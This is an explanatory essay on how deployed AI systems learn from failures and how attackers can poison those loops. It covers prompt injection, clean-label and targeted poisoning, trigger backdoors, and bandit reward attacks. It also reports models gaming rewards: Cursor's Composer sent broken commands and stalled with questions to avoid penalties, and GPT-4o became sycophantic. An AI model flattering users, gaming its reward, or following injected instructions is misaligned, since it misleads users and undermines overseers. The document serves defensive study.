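# Learning from failures after deployment, and how attackers can exploit it

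## How a deployed system learns from what goes wrong

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Developers usually freeze the weights when they release the model. An AI agent is a program that uses such a model to take actions, such as looking up a booking or issuing a refund. If nothing in the agent changes after release, it will keep making the same mistakes.

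Many developers therefore collect evidence of what goes wrong in use and feed it back into the system. Engineers often call this a data flywheel. A plainer name is a learning loop. The loop leads from an event in use to a changed system through five stages: event, record, judgement, update and release. Some researchers hope that such loops can make AI systems antifragile, meaning that shocks improve them. A shock is an unexpected failure, attack or change that a deployed system meets. Some shocks happen by chance, but people can also cause them on purpose, so learning loops interest attackers as well as engineers.

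### One failure, five stages

In an invented example, a guest asks a holiday-rental company's support agent for her money back because a flood has closed the road to the house. The agent finds the ordinary cancellation policy, applies it and refuses. The company has a separate policy for natural disasters that entitles her to a full refund, so the event to learn from is the agent's wrong refusal.

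The company's software must then record enough of the episode for someone to find the mistake later. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA does this for an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees. For each answer, the system stores the question, the reworded version it used for searching, the documents it found, the specialist component that handled the query and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Few people press the buttons, and the team collected only 495 thumbs-down in three months from about 2,000 queries a week, or roughly one for every fifty queries. A thumbs-down also doesn't show what caused the mistake. Someone had to work out, for example, that a question about vacation days in Canada had gone to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies, which held the answer. The team traced 26 of the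 495 complaints to such misrouting and estimated that another 3.2% came from badly reworded questions. It then trained replacements for the components that route and reword questions, though the two faults together explain less than a tenth of the complaints.

A deployed system can learn bad behavior when some of its failures are left out of the training data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company's software at first discarded every episode in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool. Because those failures carried no penalty, the model learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting those episodes as failures.

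Next, a person or a program judges the outcome. In the flood case, the guest may press thumbs-down, an automatic grader may compare the state of the booking with what the policy required, a judging model may read the transcript, or an employee may supply the right answer. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb in which 40 support staff judged a language model's suggestions while serving customers, over more than 5,000 cases. The staff picked the better of two suggested replies, noted whether they had used it and why, marked which documents were relevant and named any that were missing. Human experts and a second language model then looked for conflicts between these labels and what the staff had told the customer. Automatic filtering removed 14.3% of the examples before the team trained the search components and 34.5% before it trained the component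 that writes replies. Without the filter, the search found 67.0% of the relevant documents instead of 70.8%, while the correctness of the replies stayed the same.

The update turns a judgement into a lesson, which is the change the event leaves in the system. In the flood example, the lesson might be a written rule to check the disaster policy first when a guest cancels because of a natural disaster. It might also be a slight shift in the model's weights after training on this conversation and thousands of others.

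Developers normally test a changed system before releasing it, but tests can miss a bad lesson the system has learned. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to the signals that guided its training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations generally looked good and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Without any attacker's involvement, the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

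### What the loop can change

Researchers who study "self-evolving" agents sort them by the part that changes. Both *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) list the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. A feedback loop can also change the reward model that helps train the main model, or the filter that screens that model's inputs or outputs.

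Changing weights is the classical method and the most demanding. It needs training infrastructure, it risks erasing older skills (catastrophic forgetting), and each new version must be tested for safety again. At Airbnb, annotators used to work through old logs in spreadsheets, and each update took three months. The trial cut that to weeks. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours at Cursor, in which the company gathers billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interactions, computes new weights, runs its test suites and deploys the result.

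Much of this training is preference tuning. People compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the one they preferred and less likely to write ones like the other. Some developers train the model directly on these comparisons, as the Airbnb team did for its reply-writing model.

Others first train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would rate an answer. It learns to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The main model then writes many practice answers, the reward model scores them, and further training adjusts the main model's weights so that its answers score higher. An error in the reward model can therefore spread to requests that no human rated. Such errors are fairly common. Airbnb trained a model of this type to evaluate replies, and Zhao and colleagues reported about 80% agreement with expert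 judgements.

A filter blocks some of what goes into a model or comes out of it. Operators can retrain a filter without changing the main model, and some do so continuously. Spam filters that learn from incoming mail are one example.

A deployed system learns most quickly from written lessons, such as memories, rules, and skills (stored procedures that an agent can reuse). The agents in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) keep their weights frozen and store everything they learn in the software around the model. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured the effect of written lessons on a simulated bank's customer-service agent. After each conversation, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote one rule, in the form "when this happens, do that", into a memory that it could search in later conversations. Each of 97 tasks came up four times.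 Without memory, an agent built on the Mistral Large model succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. With memory, it succeeded in 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and in 17.0% when it was also shown the correct actions after a failure. Each condition ran only once. The grader never erred, so the figures describe learning from perfect feedback, which no real company has.

A written lesson can take effect in seconds, as soon as the agent stores it and a later conversation retrieves it. Replacing a model takes longer. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed the model's standing written instructions late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took around 24 hours.

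The lessons an agent writes down can be easy to read and still be wrong. At IBM, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, had agents extract one to three lessons from each run and merge near-duplicates into guidelines, with a count of how many lessons supported each. One well-supported guideline was to keep fetching pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without any memory. The pipeline counted how often a lesson recurred but did not check whether it was correct. The team also found that an early version of the merging step had silently dropped some provenance, the record of who or what produced a piece of data and through which channel it came.

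### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker tampers with what the model learns from. Evasion happens after training, when an attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. In one case the taxonomy describes, researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-website detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts, mostly simple ones such as cropping or blurring an image.

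The boundary between training and deployment is less clear when a system keeps learning after release. Even an agent with frozen weights can learn through its notes. An attacker poisons a learning loop by supplying data, feedback or events that teach the system what the attacker wants. Suppose a guest gets a refund by inventing a flood. She has evaded the agent's checks. If the loop records the episode as a success, and the agent then pays the next ten people who tell the same story, she has also poisoned the loop.

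Three incidents in the taxonomy depended on updates after release. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's Tay chatbot within 24 hours of its launch in 2016, and the company took it down. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify it. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but a company that trains on its users' ratings gives every user a little of that control.

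In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The effect normally ends with the task, but if the agent records a lesson from the episode, the injection can also affect later tasks by poisoning what the agent learns.

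### Who the attacker is, and where an outsider can act

Security researchers describe an attacker by access, knowledge, budget and goal. Access varies widely, even among outsiders. The guest in the flood case controls her own messages and perhaps a rating. If an employee does the rating, the guest can supply the example but not its label, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. Other outsiders control a document that the agent will read. Knowledge ranges from black-box, where the attacker can do little more than use the system and see its answers, to white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's design. Budget is the number of examples, ratings or accounts the attacker can use. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack efficient if it achieves a large effect with little poisoned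 data.

A targeted attack makes the system do a particular thing the attacker wants, such as refunding anyone who mentions a flood. An availability attack makes it refuse or fail at legitimate work. Researchers showed in 2008 that a filter trained on spam padded with words from ordinary mail could end up blocking ordinary mail. The equivalent in a language model is over-refusal, where a learned rule or filter is so broad that the system turns down legitimate requests. A backdoor acts only on a trigger. For example, an agent might handle every refund correctly until a message contains a certain phrase. Fendley and colleagues note that the trigger can also be something less visible, such as a type of sentence structure.

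Attacks with these goals differ in how easily a defender notices them. Vassilev and colleagues say that availability attacks usually show up in ordinary performance figures, but they call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. A backdoored model performs normally on inputs without the trigger, so it is likely to pass routine tests.

An outsider has some opening at every stage of the loop, though seldom direct access to the update itself.

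| Stage | What happens in the flood case | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A guest asks for a refund and the agent answers | Invent the flood, or plant instructions in a page the agent reads |
| Record | Software stores the conversation and any rating | Choose the wording that enters the record, or repeat the episode from many accounts |
| Judgement | A guest, employee, grader or judging model rates the answer | Rate dishonestly, or write messages that mislead the judge |
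| Update | The company retrains a model or the agent writes a rule | Supply wording that ends up in the rule, or enough similar episodes to make it look well supported |
| Release | The company tests and deploys the new version | Question the new version and see what it has learned |

The last row matters because it lets an attacker learn too. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two kinds of poisoner. A static attacker corrupts part of a dataset once, before training starts. A dynamic attacker watches the system learn and chooses each new input accordingly. In the paper's model, a small fixed share of the incoming data comes from the attacker, as it would if a few users among many were hostile, and the attacker can see the learner's whole history. Few outsiders see that much, but Bose and colleagues assume it because they want guarantees that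 hold in the worst case. They also cite earlier work in which dynamic attackers proved significantly more powerful than static ones. Even an outsider who sees only the refund agent's answers could try a story, wait for the next release, ask again from a new account, and keep or change the story depending on the reply. That allows four attempts a year if the company releases every three months, and could allow four in a day if it releases every five hours.

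## The case for systems that gain from shocks

The word "antifragile" comes from the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who wanted an opposite for "fragile". "Robust" did not fit, because a robust object, such as a steel ball that survives a fall that would break a glass, gains nothing from the shock. In *Antifragile* (2012) he wrote that "the resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better." One of his examples is bacterial resistance. When a course of antibiotics kills most of the bacteria but not all, the hardiest survive and multiply, and the population becomes more resistant to the next course.

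*Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) defines fragility and antifragility precisely, by how a thing responds when its surroundings become more variable. A shock twice as large does more than twice the damage to a fragile thing and brings more than twice the benefit to an antifragile one. Suppose a muscle gains nothing from rest, 1 unit of strength from a light session and 4 units from a session twice as hard. Alternating rest with hard sessions then brings an average of 2 units a day, while a light session every day brings 1 for the same total effort. The pattern has limits, because a heavy enough load tears the muscle. *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) points out that Taleb's account also sets a limit where volatility causes irreversible failures.

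### A robot and an oil spill

*Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) turns the idea into a design for machines that plan. Such a machine searches for a sequence of actions that leads from its present state to a goal. A shock moves it to a different state. In the paper's terms, a plan is fragile if a shock can leave the machine with no route to the goal, resilient if a route always remains, and robust if it avoids every state in which the shock can strike. An antifragile system starts out fragile to some set of shocks and eventually becomes robust or resilient to them.

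One example is a wheeled robot that crosses a warehouse by moving and turning on a grid of five by six cells. It runs into an oil spill and slides off its path, and its ordinary moves no longer work. The control software recognises the oil from camera images and unlocks two new actions, a small move and a small turn, which the robot uses to creep out. On the next trip it can avoid the known spill, cope with a new one, or plan a route straight through the oil if that is more efficient. The software can also apply what it learned to ice and slippery sand, because its stored knowledge lists them as similar surfaces.

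The robot thus does more than recover, because one shock prepares it for a range of related shocks. But the designers had built in the small steps and the knowledge about oil beforehand, and the spill only activated them. They had kept these actions hidden because a shorter list makes planning faster and finer movement needs extra sensors. If the hidden actions are not enough either, the robot needs outside help. Mujumdar and colleagues call their work "rather preliminary" and illustrate the design without measuring its performance.

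### The robustness gap

A system that learns from data can learn things that nobody programmed into it. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, want AI safety research to build on this ability. They argue that developers usually treat robustness as something to establish once, before release. The system then stays the same while attackers keep looking for weaknesses, and they note that new jailbreaks (inputs that get a language model to break its rules) often appear within days of each update to its safeguards. The world also changes after testing, and the developers' understanding of it was incomplete to begin with. A system that never encounters new situations may even become worse at handling them.

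To describe the problem formally, they use a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it can expect. Jin and Lee then distinguish two environments. The true environment has the real probabilities and rewards. The perceived environment has the ones that a company, a research group or a whole field believes in. The robustness gap at time t is

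Δ(t) = V(π\*) − V(π†).

Here π\* is the best policy in the true environment, π† is the policy that looks best in the perceived environment, and V measures each policy's value in the true environment.

The holiday-rental agent from the flood case can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Before refusing a refund, the agent can check the disaster policy at a cost of 1 unit to the company. One cancellation in a hundred follows a disaster, and wrongly refusing that guest a refund costs 200 units. Always checking costs 1 unit per cancellation, and never checking costs 2 on average. If the company believes disasters never happen, skipping the check appears to cost nothing, so the agent skips it and the robustness gap is 1 unit per cancellation. More training on the company's own practice cases would not help, because none of them contains a flood.

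Jin and Lee call cases where this gap is very large "black swans", Taleb's term for rare, severe events that people did not foresee. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that such events, which many researchers blame on a changing world, can also occur in an unchanging one if people misjudge how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. They draw on psychological findings that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and misjudge the odds of rare events. In the rental example, the rate of floods never changed, but the company had assumed it was zero.

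### Are catastrophic surprises inevitable?

Jin and Lee go further and argue that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. Their argument adapts three theorems by Lee and colleagues. In the original paper, distorted perception does no harm if a decision has only one step or the environment has only two states, because it doesn't change how the options rank. Lee and colleagues prove that with three states and two steps, the policy that looks best is not the best one for some probabilities and rewards.

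Their own insurance example shows that such a difference can be mild. A person faces a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and can buy cover for 15. Going without cover costs 10 on average. Someone who treats the 1% as 2% expects to lose 20, so they buy the cover. This choice costs them 5 more on average than going without, which is not catastrophic.

According to Jin and Lee's broader version of the theorem, for any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a perceived environment whose best policy is "catastrophically suboptimal" in the true one. This is false as stated, because if every action earns the same reward, no policy is worse than any other. Where terrible outcomes are possible, the claim is plausible but modest. A sufficiently wrong picture of the world would lead to disaster, but it does not follow that any developer has such a picture, since one can also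 construct a perceived environment that matches the true one and leads to no loss.

They also derive a lower bound on the gap: the system's error in judging its chosen policy, minus the amount by which that policy seems to beat the best one, minus the error in judging the best one. In the rental example, the company thinks that skipping the check costs nothing when it costs 2, so its first error is 2. It thinks skipping is better than checking by 1, and it judges the cost of checking correctly. The bound is therefore 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, which equals the gap. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes a large error in judging the chosen policy, and the dispute is over whether developers must make such an error.

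The historical evidence is more persuasive than the theorems. Researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier fail, then that physical objects could too, and then that an attacker could plant a backdoor during training. According to Jin and Lee, the field considered each attack unlikely or impractical until someone demonstrated it. They also infer from AI researchers' disagreement about extreme risks that at least one camp must be wrong. That is true, but a camp that happens to be right has no gap. Past surprises give developers good reason to expect more, which is all the practical proposal requires.

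### Two loops and a falling average

The proposal has a fast loop, in which developers improve the policy within their current picture of the world, and a slow loop, in which they revise that picture when an attack or failure proves it wrong. At the rental company, developers might tune the agent on the existing practice cancellations in the fast loop and add floods to the set in the slow loop.

Jin and Lee measure progress with regret, a standard measure in learning theory of how much worse a learner did than some benchmark. They average this gap over the attempts in the fast loop, then average the results over all turns of the slow loop so far. A system is antifragile if this average falls as the turns accumulate and fragile if it rises. They think few systems stay in between, because new threats keep accumulating around a system that nobody updates.

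If the gap is 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 in three successive turns, the running average falls from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0.6, as it should. But a running average is slow to reflect an increase in the gap. If the gap is 1.0, 0.2 and 0.4, it doubles in the last turn, but the average still falls from 0.6 to about 0.53.

The definition also drops the link between shock and improvement that was central to Taleb's idea. An agent that got better only because its company bought a better language model would qualify. Jin's 2024 definition was closer to Taleb's. It required regret to grow less than proportionally with the volatility of the environment, so that twice as much change would cause less than twice as much loss. Jin discusses mathematical results showing that no learner can meet this standard against an opponent who shifts the target unpredictably. He hopes that real environments change smoothly or predictably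 enough to avoid these worst cases, but an attacker has good reason to be unpredictable.

Measured regret also depends on the choice of benchmark. Jin and Lee let developers compare the system with either the best policy in the true environment or the best model that the community can feasibly build. Nobody can measure the first directly. If developers use the second, a flaw that the whole community has missed adds nothing to the measured regret.

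Jin and Lee want developers to stage small, contained shocks in simulators rather than wait for disasters, much as a vaccine prepares the immune system. Developers would also add what they learn from near misses to later tests. Jin and Lee contrast this with ordinary patching, in which a team closes each hole after someone finds it. An antifragile system would learn from one hole about related ones, and new holes would turn up less often. This prediction is clear, but their paper includes no experiment to test it, and they call the design of such systems an open problem.

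### Learning that never stops

Other researchers make a similar recommendation without using Taleb's term. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with rewards for good outcomes. Its most famous products, such as the Go program AlphaGo, learned before they were put to use and then stayed fixed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They limit the argument to what they call measurable deployment, where the system still receives a reward signal after release but the world is too complex for it to find an ideal policy with the resources it has. They argue that a ride-hailing service always has more to learn, unlike a draughts program that has already solved its game.

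Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why training before release cannot be enough. A system's actions change the situations it faces next, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes. The environment also changes with seasons, markets and worn parts. People revise the goals, for instance after a new law. And some situations, including black swans, never came up in training. They accept that periodic retraining is a form of learning, but object that performance falls until a person notices and orders the next retraining. They would rather let the system decide when to update.

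In a small simulation of this decline, an agent learns to swing a rod upright and hold it there while rust gradually stiffens the joint. One version keeps learning for all 250,000 steps. The researchers also save a copy every 30,000 steps and run it without further learning. With a clean joint, the frozen copies match the learner once it has mastered the task. With a rusting joint, they get worse because they never learned to push hard enough. The pattern holds across 30 runs, though the researchers acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the difference. The experiment covers wear but not attack, because rust isn't deliberate and the reward is calculated directly from the rod's true position and movement and the force applied.

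Proponents' first example from industry is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. It is made by the company behind the Composer model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method needs data from the latest version of the model, so the company releases a version, collects users' reactions and trains again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

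The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changes, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, so the benefit is fewer interruptions. If programmers used to accept 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790 for the same work, and dismiss 487 instead of 700.

The ride-hailing company Lyft began a similar project in early 2020, when the pandemic had upset its market and it wanted algorithms that coped better with shocks. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the software, which pairs waiting riders with free drivers every few seconds. The new version also estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 and another earns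 $150, the estimate is the average, $225. The software then corrects its estimates after each trip. Suppose a driver in Oakland takes a $45 fare to San Francisco, where the estimate is $200. Ignoring a discount for time, the trip was worth $245, which is $20 more than expected, so the software raises the Oakland estimate by a fraction of that $20.

Lyft tested the method by switching it on and off across its markets for a month. While it was on, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and it introduced the method everywhere in 2021.

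These are substantial results from working businesses, but Cursor compared a new model with its predecessor, and Lyft compared a new matching method with the one it replaced. Neither company reports how its new system would have done if it had stopped learning on the day of release, so the results don't show how much continued learning helped.

The results also do not show that shocks made either system stronger. On New Year's Eve in Miami, demand rose, drivers were scarce, and Lyft's estimate of a driver's value climbed above the previous week's level. The estimate returned to normal within days, which shows resilience, but Azagirre and colleagues do not report whether the system handled the next holiday better because of the shock.

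Cursor's later work on Composer comes closer to Taleb's idea. Jackson and colleagues describe how the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it lost no reward for code it did not write. If this had continued, the model would have made far fewer edits, but the team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. They treat each such trick as a bug report that helps them improve the training system. The failure did improve that system, but only because people noticed, understood and fixed it.

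### When an opponent supplies the shocks

Jin and Lee acknowledge that some shocks come from adversaries, who "can adapt faster than the agent's slow loop can track". They want developers to test against attackers who gain new abilities over time, to run dangerous tests in sandboxes where they cannot hurt real users, and to release new versions to a small group first. They also warn that publishing a weakness too early may help attackers exploit it.

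In all of this, the attacker finds holes and so shows the defenders where to look. Jin and Lee say much less about an attacker who wants the system to learn from the attack. In one of their examples, a security program automatically analyses near misses from new intrusion attempts and adds them to the simulation in which future models train. Whoever makes the intrusion attempts therefore supplies part of the training material. A sandbox contains the damage from a test, but the next model can still learn a bad lesson there and carry it outside.

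Behdin and colleagues deal with the problem by limiting their claim to cases where an evaluative signal "exists and can be trusted", and they acknowledge that even a failing sensor could poison what a system learns. Yet they count click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions among the reliable signals, and some of these cost much more to fake than others. A false click costs almost nothing, while a false ride costs at least a fare. One user's choices are a tiny part of 400 million requests a day, but in a rare situation the system may have data from only a few users, and an attacker could be posing as most of them.

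Behdin and colleagues also answer the objection that a fixed policy is safer because developers can test it thoroughly before release. They reply that fixed policies either degrade as the world changes or need people to step in, and that both carry risks. Security is a further argument for their view, since a trick that works against a frozen system keeps working until someone repairs it. Their case is good against freezing a system forever, but weaker against retraining every few months and inspecting the data first, because the delay they want to remove also gives people time to notice an attack. Behdin and colleagues do recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can switch to if the learner misbehaves.

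### What a falling average can hide

Even with good monitoring, operators have to decide what to watch, and under Jin and Lee's definition they would watch an average. Suppose a system meets 1,000 equally common situations and starts with a gap of 0.10 in each. After it learns from experience, the gap falls to 0.049 in 999 of them but rises to 1.0 in the last, which an attacker has chosen. The average gap has halved to about 0.05, or (999 × 0.049 + 1.0) / 1,000, so the system counts as antifragile even though the gap is ten times as large in the situation the attacker cares about.

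The average gives that situation a weight of one in a thousand because it was that rare when the company took the measurement. An attacker who can trigger it at will can make it more common. At the rental company, the trigger might be a refund request that mentions a particular village. Once the agent has learned to pay such requests, the attacker can send as many as the company will accept. These requests would have to make up more than 5% of all traffic before the average gap returned to its starting value of 0.10, and until then the company's figures would still show an improvement.

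## How far a chosen shock can push a learner

An attacker who wants the rental agent to pay false claims has to outweigh the honest evidence. The amount of hostile data needed depends on what the learner accepts and how much honest data it has on the same point. For simple learners, it is possible to calculate both the effect of a given attack and a limit that no attack can exceed.

### A running average under attack

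Suppose the rental company's software estimates how much to pay a guest whose heating fails. After each settled case, it moves its estimate a little towards the amount in that case:

new estimate = (1 − h) × old estimate + h × amount in the new case.

The number h is the learning rate. With h = 0.01, each case moves the estimate 1% of the way to the new amount. Lyft's matching software corrects its estimates of drivers' earnings in much the same way.

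Suppose the right amount is $50 and every honest case comes to exactly that. A share e of the cases is hostile, and the software ignores any case more than R dollars away from $50. The attacker does best by claiming $50 + R every time. The average incoming amount is then $50 + eR, and a running average settles around that value, so the long-run shift is eR. If 5% of the cases are hostile and R is $10, the estimate ends up $0.50 too high.

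The learning rate does not appear in this result, so a lower rate slows the attack but does not reduce the eventual shift. With a learning rate of h = 0.01, half of the shift happens within about 69 cases, and with h = 0.001 it takes about 693. Recovery after the attack stops is equally slow.

A company that knew the right amount would not need to estimate it, so a real filter has to compare new cases with the current estimate. The attacker can then claim R dollars more than whatever the estimate is now, and the permitted claim rises with it. If the estimate is already s dollars too high, a hostile case raises it by hR and an honest case lowers it by hs. The two effects balance when eR = (1 − e)s, which gives

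s = eR / (1 − e).

At a hostile share of 5%, the shift is $0.53, hardly more than before. The difference grows with the hostile share, as the table shows for R = $10.

| Hostile share of cases | Shift if the filter is centred on the true value | Shift if it is centred on the current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.50 | $0.53 |
| 20% | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| 40% | $4.00 | $6.67 |
| 49% | $4.90 | $9.61 |
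| 60% | $6.00 | no limit |

In the last row the formula gives $15, but the estimate never settles there. Once it passes $60, the software discards the honest cases at $50 as outliers because they are more than $10 away. Only hostile cases then count, and each one pushes the estimate higher. With h = 0.01, the estimate rises by an average of $0.02 per case just before it passes $60 and by $0.06 afterwards. The threshold for this is a hostile share of one half, where eR / (1 − e) equals R.

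In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) derived the same formula for software that detects unusual network traffic. Their detector converts each request into a list of numbers, averages recent requests to find a centre, and flags any request too far from it. The attacker sends harmless-looking requests to drag the centre towards a real attack until the detector accepts that attack. If the attacker supplies 5% of the data, the centre moves by at most 0.053 times the permitted distance on average, however long the attack lasts. A simulation of 500,000 steps, repeated ten times, followed the predicted curve.

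Honest requests vary, so some fall outside the permitted distance long before the share of hostile requests reaches one half. Kloft and Laskov therefore make the detector return to an earlier safe state and temporarily stop learning if it starts rejecting too many honest requests. With these false alarms limited to 1%, the bound at 5% poisoning rises only from 0.053 to 0.063. This safeguard assumes someone can tell which rejected requests were honest.

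A learner can also protect itself by keeping all its past data. Each new request then counts for less than the one before, so an attacker soon has to send enormous numbers of them. Suppose the detector starts with n requests and the attacker controls everything that arrives afterwards. Moving the centre by five times the permitted distance takes 5n requests if the detector keeps only n at a time, but about 147n if it keeps them all. However, keeping them all also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes in traffic, which was the reason for letting it learn.

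A detector with a short memory is easy to exploit. Kloft and Laskov tried attacks from 20 classes on recorded web traffic, with a detector window of 250 requests and an attacker who fully controlled what arrived. The attacker had to replace at most 35% of the window before the detector accepted the attack.

### Why rare failures are easy to fake

The hostile share in the formula is a share of the data behind one particular estimate, not of all the service's data. Across a large service, even 5% would be a lot, let alone one half. The following example is invented, and its conclusion is an inference from the formula, not a published finding.

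A service handles 10 million interactions, including 200 genuine failures in which the agent wrongly refused guests whose road was blocked by a landslide. An attacker manufactures 300 more. These make up 0.003% of all the data but 60% of the landslide cases the system learns from. If the software keeps a separate estimate for such claims, the attacker has added enough cases to make the honest ones look like outliers. If the attacker had aimed the same 300 cases at a common complaint with a million honest examples, the estimate would have moved by a third of a cent.

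The attack can be cheap. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (2025) lists prices of about $0.30 for a fake Facebook or X account and $0.03 for a Google account with a verified phone number. At those prices, 300 accounts would cost between $9 and $90, though fake bookings would cost more.

How much the fakes' 60% share of the landslide cases affects the learner depends on how separately it treats rare cases. Neither the 300 fakes nor the 200 genuine failures would much change a single average over all 10 million interactions. A separate written rule about landslides might be based entirely on those 500 cases. A language model falls somewhere between these, because training on one kind of request also changes its answers to similar ones.

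The problem gets worse as a system improves, because genuine failures become rarer while the attacker can produce as many fakes as before. If the company's fixes cut genuine landslide failures from 200 to 50, the same 300 fakes make up 86% of the evidence.

### Learners that choose by trial

A running average has no effect on which data it receives, but many deployed systems do affect theirs, because they see results only for the option they chose. A shop that shows a visitor one advertisement does not find out whether the visitor would have clicked on another. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, the learner chooses one of K options and sees only its reward. Regret here is how much less reward the learner gets than one that chooses the best option every time.

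A well-known method, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each option a score and picks the highest. In one version the score is

average reward so far + 3σ√(ln t / N),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards, t is the number of the round and N is how often the learner has tried this option. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty. It gives neglected options another chance, but it shrinks as evidence builds up. An option whose average is σ below the leader's needs a bonus of at least σ to be chosen again, which happens only while N is below about 9 ln t. UCB therefore spends very few rounds on options that look inferior.

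*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows how an attacker can exploit this limited exploration. The attacker wants the learner to choose a particular inferior option. It sees each choice and its reward, and can lower the reward before the learner receives it. It does this only when the learner picks a different option. Once the other options look bad, the learner seldom tries them, so the attacker seldom has to act. If there are two options and the attacker makes the better one look worse by σ, the theorem limits the learner to trying the better option at most about 126 times in a million rounds and 189 times in a billion. The total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The same holds for epsilon-greedy, a simpler method that usually picks the best option so far and occasionally picks at random,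 provided that it explores less and less over time.

Few outsiders have the access needed to change genuine feedback on its way to the learner. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, studied an attacker who can only add records, as someone with fake accounts can. Each record must look valid, such as a rating from one to five stars, but it may concern any option, not just the one the learner last tried. If four genuine ratings of a restaurant average 4.5 stars, three one-star ratings bring the average down to 3. UCB counts all seven ratings, so the fakes lower the average and also reduce the uncertainty it assigns to that average. Zeng and colleagues prove that the learner then ignores the option for a period that grows exponentially with the number of records it holds. The number of fakes needed shrinks toward zero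 as a share of all rounds, even if the attacker can add only small batches from time to time. The attack fails unless the lowest valid rating is clearly below the average of the option the attacker wants to promote.

### What a robust learner can guarantee

These attacks succeed with so little manipulation because ordinary methods rely on a small amount of early evidence. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) examines how much better a learner could do if it expected some false feedback. The paper measures an attack by its total corruption, C. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in each round. An attacker who completely falsifies 300 rounds therefore has a C of 300.

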